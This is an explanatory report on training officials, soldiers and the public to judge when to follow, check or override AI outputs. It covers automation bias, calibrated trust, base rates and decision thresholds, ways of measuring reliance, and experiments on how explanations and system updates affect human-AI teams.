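# Training policymakers and the public to judge when to trust or override AI in government and military work

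## What people are being trained to judge

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now summarise files, rank cases, flag threats and propose courses of action for people in government and the armed forces. Most of their output is right but some is wrong, so the people who receive it have to decide, case by case, whether to trust or override it. Research on that decision began with pilots, ships' crews and factory operators, and now also covers caseworkers, commanders, legislators and ordinary citizens. Governments and armed forces have begun to train people to make this decision.

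Suppose a benefits officer opens a forty-page claim with an AI summary on top. According to the summary, the applicant resigned from his last job, which would bar the claim. But on page 12 there is a letter from the employer announcing redundancies, and the applicant's name is on the list. The officer can follow the summary and refuse the claim. She can check it by reading the rest of the file and perhaps ringing the employer, while other claimants wait. Or she can override it and decide based on the letter. An override is any human decision that departs from what a system recommends or is about to do. The letter looks decisive, but the applicant may have resigned a week before the redundancies took effect, and his resignation may be on page 31, which the software has processed and she has not yet read.

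Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which offers information or a recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The training aims for appropriate reliance, which is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The number of people who face such choices has grown fast. GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's portal to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 and now carries Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the total at the start of July 2026. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same total in September, out of a workforce of 3 million, and told a conference that about half a million of them use generative AI nearly every day. The department had roughly 80,000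 users of any generative AI when the second Trump administration took office (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week as Harper's report, attributes its higher figure to a top Pentagon official. The two September figures conflict, but Mazol's matches the July count and may have been out of date.

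Much of this is office work. But the Maven Smart System, a military platform that combines battlefield data and supports targeting, has more than 100,000 users of its own (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### Misuse, trust and calibration

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, which organized research on people and automation under four terms. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they traced much of it to false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the remaining tasks to the operator.

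No amount of training cures abuse of automation. If a manager gives the benefits officer 200 AI summaries a day and tells her to verify each one, she will either skim or fall behind, however well she understands the software. Parasuraman and Riley observed that abuse by managers can produce misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (using it too little) among operators. Both problems were familiar in the military by 2001, when *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from the finding that both were common.

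Parasuraman and Riley listed trust as one of several influences on the use of automation. Lee and See made it central in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. The benefits officer trusts the summary when she feels confident in it before opening the file, and she relies on it when she signs the refusal because of it.

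The distinction between trust and reliance matters in practice because a course can change how people answer a questionnaire about trust without changing their decisions. Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and an operator may distrust a controller but use it anyway because six other tasks are waiting. Self-confidence also matters. In a study they cite of a car navigation aid, the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who believed they could manage without it, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

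Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An analyst has calibrated trust if she accepts a tool's translations of printed news reports but rereads its translations of handwritten notes because she has found many errors there. Lee and See illustrated trusting too much and trusting too little with cases that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

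Lee and See also described two properties of trust that later summaries tend to omit. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. If a system's accuracy falls from 95% on routine claims to 60% on claims with foreign documents, and the officer's trust hardly changes, her resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A soldier who "trusts GenAI.mil" as a whole has trust of low specificity, because the portal offers three companies' models for very different jobs. From this they drew a rule for designers that applies equally to trainers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

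Knowing how often a tool is right is not enough to judge which of its outputs to trust. Suppose that 90 of 100 summaries are right and the officer knows this rate. If she follows all of them, she accepts ten wrong ones. If she has time to check ten and picks them at random, she can expect to find one error and miss the other nine. To do better, she needs signs that a particular summary is likely to be wrong, such as a conflict with the file or a type of claim the tool handles badly.

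Even well-calibrated trust has limits as a goal. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of a report on human-AI teaming that a US National Academies committee wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory, cites conflicting experiments on whether calibration alone improves joint performance. One explanation is that calibration makes no difference when a person and a system tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. For example, an officer who would misread the same ambiguous form as the software gains little from knowing its error rate. The chapter also notes that people may sensibly rely on a system that does a task worse than they would if that frees them for something more important, so the decision to follow, check or override it depends partly on what other work they have to do.

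### Errors in both directions

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. An intelligence analyst who used to compare three sources but now reads only the software's summary of them shows this bias, even when the summary is correct. The bias produces two kinds of error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found both where decision aids are imperfect.

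A commission error is acting on a wrong output. The benefits officer commits one if she refuses the claim because of a mistaken summary, even though the employer's letter is open in front of her. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a watch officer overlooks a small boat on the radar screen because the detection software raised no alarm. In an omission error there is no advice to weigh, so teaching people only to question a system's answers does not teach them to notice when it has missed something.

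Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide. For example, a food-safety manager might go back to choosing inspections by instinct after her ranking software fails to flag one filthy restaurant, even though the software's list has turned up more violations than hers all year. If her instinct were the better guide, dropping the software would be sound judgement. Similarly, accepting a mistake is not always a sign of automation bias, because an official may check with reasonable care and still miss the error. Workload, experience and self-confidence, among other things, contribute to both tendencies, and the same person can show both in the same week.

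*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 synthesis of many experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but often did worse than the better of the two alone. Bad choices about when to follow the AI and when to override it are a likely cause of this shortfall. The paper also notes that it is useful to know that language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent falsehoods, but that catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure is a different skill. This matters for any training programme because a knowledge test does not measure that skill.

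### Teammate or tool

By the time the National Academies committee reported in 2022, the US military envisioned intelligent machines as partners to human operators, not only as tools, according to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021). *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, another chapter of the committee's report, sets out what that would require. It uses a definition of a team from research on military teams, which dates to the 1950s. Under that definition, members share goals, have assigned roles, and depend on one another's work. Members of a good team also share a mental model, a working picture of the task and of one another, which lets each anticipate what the others will need.

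An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not teammates because they have no role in the task or understanding of it. Several scouts who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team in this sense either. In the committee's view, an AI system qualifies as a teammate only if its work and the human's are interdependent and it has some autonomy in carrying out its part. A drone that searches one bank of a river while a crew searches the other, and changes its route when the crew reports a sighting, comes close to meeting these conditions, but a chatbot that drafts a memo does not.

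People who use AI as a tool have to judge its outputs. In a human-AI team, where people and AI systems do interdependent parts of one task, they also have to predict what the system is about to do, know what information it has, and recognise when to take over part of the work.

In 2021, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the teammate metaphor altogether. He argued that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but designers may be unable to build one, and the word will then mislead or disappoint users. He preferred terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human purposes and that people remain in control. His concern has support in older work by Lee and See, who warned that software built as a conversational partner may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it, form false expectations, and trust it inappropriately.

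The committee conceded that current AI systems fell well short of a good teammate. It kept the word "teammate" as a standard to build towards, and argued that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It also pointed out that the armed forces have long worked with birds and mammals, so a military team need not be all human. Above all, it held that the human should be in charge, for both ethical and practical reasons, and that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equal in responsibility or authority.

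This answer works well for engineers, who will read the definition, but less well for a recruit who hears "teammate" in a briefing and interprets it from experience with human teammates. For training purposes, Shneiderman's argument seems stronger, at least for the systems most people use. Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that the military's intelligent systems were still largely tools. The boundary has since moved somewhat. By April 2026, Harper notes, Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with some independence. These agents have the autonomy in the committee's test, but not necessarily the shared understanding.

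### Who has to decide what

Operators and caseworkers judge single outputs, often in minutes or seconds. Whether they can override an output depends on more than their skill. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee summarised, held that meaningful control requires freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An officer whose supervisor questions every departure from the software's recommendation is not realistically free to choose. Some laws now require both trained users and a real power to override.

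Commanders and managers decide where a system is used, for which tasks, and how much time their people get to check it. US policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement by commanders as well as operators. They can exercise that judgement in earlier decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, as well as through real-time control. A commander's typical mistake is therefore what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, which is automating a task without due regard for how this affects human performance. Its effects appear in the work of the people who have to use the system.

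Policymakers (legislators, ministers and the most senior officials) set the rules and budgets for such systems. They also use the output, often second hand. According to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Pentagon officials were openly using GenAI.mil in June 2026 to produce reports to Congress. A legislator who reads such a report has no file to compare it with and may not know which passages a model wrote. For the legislator, checking the report starts with asking who wrote it, from what sources, and who verified it.

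Members of the public use AI themselves and also live with decisions that others have made with it. The National Academies committee made a similar distinction between active users and passive users, whose dealings with others pass through a technology they did not choose. The applicant in the benefits office is a passive user who never saw the summary. He can appeal the refusal but can't override the AI, and to argue his appeal well he first needs to find out that software played a part in the decision.

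## How to decide whether to follow, check or override an output

An air-defence officer thinks an approaching aircraft is friendly, but her identification software classifies it as hostile. In exercises the software has been right about 90% of the time, on hostile and friendly aircraft alike, and she has been right about 70% of the time. The software's better record is a reason to follow it, but the right decision also depends on how common hostile aircraft are, whether she and the software tend to make the same mistakes, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

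A short rule from probability theory combines these facts. Nobody will do the arithmetic during an engagement, but commanders and trainers can do it beforehand, and the answers are often far from what people would guess.

### Combining two judgements

The rule uses odds. If three out of four aircraft are hostile, the odds that any one of them is hostile are 3 to 1. The odds before anyone judges the aircraft are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. Each judgement multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how often that judgement occurs with hostile aircraft divided by how often it occurs with friendly ones.

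The software classifies 90% of hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 10% of friendly ones, so its factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The officer mistakes 30% of hostile aircraft for friendly and correctly recognises 70% of friendly ones, so the factor for her "friendly" is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The 9 is simply the odds that the software is right, and the 0.43 is the odds that the officer is wrong. When a person and a system disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the system's answer is the true one are therefore:

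*posterior odds = prior odds × odds that the system is right × odds that the person is wrong*

If hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 1 × 9 × 0.43, or about 3.86, which is a 79% chance that the aircraft is hostile. Counting gives the same answer. Among 500 hostile and 500 friendly aircraft, this disagreement would occur for 135 hostile and 35 friendly aircraft, and 135 out of 170 is 79%.

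The officer's doubt does lower the chance, which would be 90% without it. If a colleague of equal skill independently agreed with her, the chance would drop to 62%, and if a third such officer did too, it would fall below half.

### Base rates

If only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the chance that this aircraft is hostile falls to about 4%. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 100 would be hostile, and the same disagreement would arise over 27 hostile aircraft and 693 friendly ones. The software is as accurate as before, but there are so many friendly aircraft that its mistakes about them outnumber its correct warnings. Even if the officer agreed with the software, the chance would be only about 18%. Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 also had far more friendly than enemy aircraft overhead.

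Giving too little weight to such figures is called base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with the standard example from medicine. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Physicians asked for this probability have often answered 80%. The problem is easier when stated in whole numbers, like the 27 and 693 aircraft above, but it still requires some mental arithmetic.

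The phrase "90% accurate" can mislead. Here it means that the software correctly identifies 90 of every 100 hostile aircraft and 90 of every 100 friendly ones. A supplier might instead mean that 90% of the aircraft the software flagged in a test were hostile. That figure already includes the base rate of the test, so anyone who multiplies it by prior odds counts the base rate twice. It also doesn't apply where the base rate is different. If half the aircraft in the test were hostile but only one in 100 encountered on patrol is, the share of correct flags drops from 90% to about 8%, even though the software hasn't changed.

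An AI system can also learn the wrong base rate from its training data. In an online experiment, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to classify patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI model. One version of the model was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The sample was small and the patients were fictitious, but real tools can go wrong in the same way, for example if developers train one during a dengue outbreak and clinics still use it after the outbreak ends.

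### Shared mistakes

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the software's errors and the officer's errors are independent, meaning that, for an aircraft of a given type, a mistake by the software makes a mistake by the officer neither more nor less likely. If both work from the same blurred radar track, they will often make mistakes together.

If the officer and the software made mistakes independently, the accuracies above would mean that both were wrong about 3% of aircraft. Suppose that the true figure is 7%, with hostile and friendly aircraft equally common. When both judge an aircraft hostile, the chance that they are right is then 90.5% instead of 95.5%. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right rises from 79% to 88%, because most of the officer's correct answers now match the software's. Shared mistakes therefore make agreement less reassuring, and they also give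 a less accurate person less reason to override the software when the two disagree.

There is good evidence that people and AI systems share mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets from medical diagnosis, misinformation detection and other fields. They simulated a procedure in which one person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. The tiebreaker chose the correct answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right, so the cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

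The officer may also know something that the software does not, for instance if she has just heard the pilot on the radio. The relevant figure is then her accuracy on cases like this one, rather than her overall 70%. The same applies to the software. If its accuracy falls to 60% in heavy radar clutter, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 39%, at even prior odds, and the officer's judgement becomes the better guide. Such figures come from tests, and test conditions may not resemble those where she works.

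Deciding case by case whether to follow a system can improve accuracy only if some of its errors are systematic. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all the errors are random, the most accurate policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system.

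### Stakes

If striking a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one through, firing makes sense only when the odds that the aircraft is hostile exceed 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. A 79% chance that it is hostile is therefore not enough to justify firing. In general, the probability threshold for acting is the harm from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly failing to act.

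At 79%, the officer should therefore hold fire, even though the software is probably right. If she and the software agreed, the 95.5% chance would be above the threshold if their errors were independent, but with the overlapping errors described above, the chance would be 90.5%, just below it. A modest error in the assumption about independence can reverse the decision, and few people would think to check that assumption.

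The threshold depends on the action being considered. Ordering a ship's crew to take cover does little harm if the alarm is false, so a commander might reverse the ratio by treating a missed attack as ten times worse than a false alarm, and give the order at any probability above 9%. The same classification can then justify taking cover but fall far short of justifying shooting. Somebody has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, because the mathematics doesn't supply that ratio. A commander is better placed to decide before the aircraft appears than an operator is afterwards.

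### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when it might change the decision and is expected to prevent more loss than it causes. For example, an officer might count a missed threat as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 10. If there is a 79% chance that the target is a threat, holding fire has an expected loss of 0.79 and firing about 2.1, so without more information the officer holds fire. A check that always showed whether the target was a threat would remove the expected loss, so it is worth making if it causes a loss of less than 0.79.

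Real checks are imperfect, so suppose a second sensor is 95% accurate and makes its errors independently. If it indicates "hostile", the probability rises to nearly 99% and the officer fires. If it indicates "friendly", she holds. The sensor's mistakes leave an expected loss of about 0.14, which is about 0.65 less than if she had not consulted it.

By contrast, asking another officer with a 70% record can't change what she does. If he says "friendly", she holds. If he says "hostile", the odds rise from 3.86 to 9, which is still below 10, so she also holds. By this reckoning his opinion is worth nothing, though asking for it might reassure her. The 95% sensor wouldn't help on its own either if only one aircraft in 100 were hostile, because a "hostile" reading would bring the probability to just 43%.

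The officer can work out in advance at which probabilities a given check could matter. With the 95% sensor and these stakes, the officer should hold without checking if the probability is below about 34%, and fire without checking if it is above 99.5%. Between those limits, the sensor's reading can change the decision. The range is narrower once the officer accounts for the time and attention the check takes from other aircraft.

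Office work allows a simpler version. The value of reading the file behind an AI summary is roughly the chance that the summary is wrong, times the chance that reading will expose the error, times the harm from letting it through. If 10% of summaries are wrong, reading catches 80% of the errors, and a wrongful refusal leads to 20 hours of appeals and corrections, then reading saves 1.6 hours on average, so a half-hour read is well worth it. For a type of claim in which only 1% of summaries are wrong, reading saves about ten minutes, and the half-hour is better spent elsewhere. This estimate leaves out the harm to the claimant, which may be much greater than the agency's lost time, and the risk that the reader will "correct" a summary that was right.

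The tiebreaking procedure that Berger and colleagues simulated, which adds a second person's opinion, was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. It required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. People and the AI disagreed on about 34 cases in every 100, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who saw the advice were right in about 17 or 18 of the 34, and the tiebreakers in about 21. On these averages, accepting the AI's answer at every disagreement would have been as accurate as using the tiebreaker. The procedure may still be worth the extra time where the law or the public expects a person to approve each decision.

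### How researchers measure reliance

How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they use it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Suppose seven of ten recommendations are right and a person follows seven. If those are the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person instead follows all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones, only four decisions are correct, although the rate of agreement is still 70%. A person who could not tell right advice from wrong, and followed 70% of it at random, would average 58% accuracy.

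They instead sort decisions into a two-by-two table, by whether the advice was right or wrong and whether the person followed or rejected it. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both produce correct decisions. The two mistakes are following wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejecting right advice (under-reliance). The table also implies a limit on how much overriding can help. If a system is 90% accurate, anyone who rejects more than 20% of its output will do worse than the system alone. Only 10% of the output is wrong, so even if they catch every error, they will also reject more than 10% that was right.

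Final accuracy can mislead as well. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical aids for people using a system that is right 70% of the time. Both aids raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. One makes people follow less advice, but all the advice they follow is right. The other makes them follow nearly all the advice, and the little they reject is right. A trainer who looked only at the accuracy scores would think the aids equally good.

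Even the two-by-two table does not reveal whether the advice made any difference. If an official already had the right answer and the AI then gave the same one, she may have ignored it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and once afterwards, and they count only the cases in which the person's initial answer and the advice differ. They define two measures:

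- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the original answer.

Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI whose advice was right on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own in 72% of the cases where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. Participants switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right, which suggests that they were mostly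 sticking to their own opinions. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, participants switched in 39% of the cases where it was right and 31% of the cases where it was wrong, a modest sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two things. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias is the general readiness to follow advice of either kind. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts the two rates of following into positions on a bell curve and takes the difference:

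*d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A person who follows 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a *d′* of about 1, and a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a *d′* of 0. The switching rates in the hotel experiment give a *d′* of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and indicate a strong bias towards people's own first answers.

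The difference between sensitivity and bias matters for training because a lecture on AI errors can make officials more suspicious of every output, which changes their bias but not their sensitivity. Bias still matters, because the best threshold depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues, who apply the theory to checking AI-assisted work, treat over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient given the consequences of missing an error.

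*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of them asked people to decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice, but the review found no agreed set of measures. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether agreeing or switching was a good decision. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were novices.

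More fundamentally, all these measures judge decisions by hindsight. The officer who held fire at 79% made the right decision given the stakes, but in 79% of such cases the aircraft will turn out to be hostile and a researcher would record under-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the common definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. It proposes comparing people with a rational decision-maker given the same task and information. The shortfall then divides into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and a loss from failing to tell the cases apart. This test is fairer, especially for soldiers and officials, whose two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. To use it, researchers must state the probabilities and how harmful each kind of mistake is, which many experiments leave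 out.

### When more detail makes advice more persuasive

One popular suggestion is to show people how a system arrived at its answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from an AI model, which had assessed the photographs alone, the specifications alone and both together. One group saw only the overall advice, and another also saw the two separate assessments. The other two groups saw the same displays with written explanations added.

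The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right on exactly 75% of them. The table gives the percentage of all decisions that fell into each category.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
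| Overall advice and separate assessments | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Overall advice, explained | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Overall advice and separate assessments, all explained | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Across the four groups, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so more than two-thirds of overrides replaced a correct answer with a mistake. Participants were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice.

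They did better than random overriding at the same rate, which would have produced about 60% correct decisions. They were about 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. But right advice was three times as common, so that ratio would have had to exceed three for their overrides to do more good than harm. With a system that is 90% accurate, the ratio would have to exceed nine.

Accuracy rose with each addition to the display, mainly because people followed more advice, both right and wrong. Their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*) rose only from about 0.31 with the barest display to 0.38 with the fullest. The display had its clearest effect when the two separate assessments agreed. Participants who could see the agreement followed right advice more often (80% against 71%) but caught fewer errors (25% against 37.5%). Seeing disagreement made no difference. Agreement was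 not a sign that the advice was correct, because the researchers had fixed accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments came from the same model and could share its errors, just as the officer and the software could both be misled by one blurred radar track.

The participants were not car dealers, received a fixed payment, and never learned which of their decisions had been right. People with more at stake and regular feedback might do better. Every participant had AI advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice helped. The fullest display left people slightly worse at catching errors, but an interface designer who measured only agreement or accuracy would have called it a success.

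### When a person and an AI do better together

If people often override the wrong outputs, an organisation may ask whether it should have a person in the loop at all. The largest early attempt to answer this question, which Peh and colleagues cite, is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in performance in standard deviations to compare results across tasks. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

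The average combines two opposite results. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with AI 90%.

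Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. A person who knows birds can see which of the AI's answers are absurd, while a person who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for deciding when to override it.

Most of those experiments predate widespread use of large language models. The same researchers have since built a pipeline in which AI agents find new studies, extract the numbers and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the pipeline's findings up to October 2026, which cover 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier review. The findings are similar to the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better, people alone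 or AI alone, by 0.35.

The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. This matters to anyone who reads such studies before buying a system, because a trial that only compares staff with and without AI cannot show whether the staff improve the AI's output or make it worse. The pipeline may also extract some data incorrectly, and the researchers have checked for this only in small samples. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models studied are probably weaker than those now in use. With stronger models, it would be even harder for a person to improve accuracy by overriding the output.

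In the newer analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. AI explanations made no significant difference in the earlier review, but in the newer analysis they were associated with larger gains over people alone. The used-car experiment suggests this is partly because explanations lead people to follow a system that is usually right. These comparisons are exploratory, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

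Some recent experiments find that teams of people and AI outperform both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order using a conventional optimisation program, a language model, or both. People who received the language model's recommendations, which drew on the program's output, scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with only the program, and the language model with the program but no person.

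## Knowing what a system can and cannot do

Suppose software summarises 1,000 benefit claims and gets 950 right, so it is 95% accurate. Forty of the claimants held two jobs at once. The software tends to mix up their two employers, and it gets 20 of those 40 summaries wrong. It gets only 30 of the other 960 wrong, or about 3%. An officer who knows only the overall figure will trust a summary about a claimant with two jobs as much as any other, although half of those summaries are wrong.

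She would find about two errors if she read 40 files at random, but 20 if she read the 40 files of people with two jobs. She can identify those files only because the application form asks about other jobs. If the errors depended on something she could not see, such as an employer's payroll software, knowing the pattern would not help her choose which files to read.

A claim also belongs to several types at once. It may involve two jobs, payslips in Portuguese and a handwritten reference, for example. Narrower types describe a claim better, but they contain fewer past claims from which to estimate an error rate, so users can know only roughly where a system fails.

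### How users learn where a system fails

A user's picture of what a system can and cannot do is part of their mental model of it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people learn a system's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

In one experiment, paid volunteers played an online game in which they inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI assistant called Marvin labelled each object "defective" or "not defective". The true labels were random, so nobody could become good at judging the objects. Players could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, for example every object that was both blue and square.

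*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the payoffs for one version of the game. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its labels would also earn nothing on average. A player who worked out the rule and accepted every label except those on blue squares would earn $3.20 per 100 objects.

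Players learned the boundary more easily when it had few conditions and when Marvin failed on every object that met them, not just on some. The number of possible rules may help explain this. If each object has five visible features with two possible values each, 40 different rules combine two features, and with ten features there are 180. Sporadic errors also keep players from eliminating possible rules quickly, because one correct label on a blue square no longer shows that Marvin labels all blue squares correctly.

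These experiments predate the spread of language models into offices, and the game was much simpler than office work. Players learned at once whether they had been right, whereas a benefits officer may not find out until an appeal months later. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a later user study that used a computer war game. The researchers sabotaged the AI so that it stopped fighting in certain situations, such as when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players with better mental models of the AI made better decisions about when to use it. Some also used their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left, so that the failure never occurred. Similarly, an officer who knows that her software mixes up employers could submit the records of each job separately.

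The same paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict. There is still little evidence on which kinds of error people learn most easily. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of error.

### Updates that move the errors

An update that makes a system more accurate can still lead its users to make worse decisions. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. If 100 of every 1,000 patients are elderly and all 20 errors involve them, the system is wrong about one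 in five of the patients whose predictions she no longer checks.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in the assembly-line game by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players' results improved when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced new errors, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the boundary again.

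Under these payoffs, the loss can be large. Suppose Marvin's errors move from the blue squares to entirely different objects, which make up 15% of the total. For every 100 objects, a player who keeps using the old rule now rejects 20 correct labels and accepts 65 correct and 15 wrong ones. She earns 20 cents instead of $3.20.

To measure the problem, the researchers defined a compatibility score:

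*compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right*

A compatibility score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers then trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, with far more data for the second model in each pair. The second model always performed better, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model got 60% of the cases wrong that the old model had got right. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

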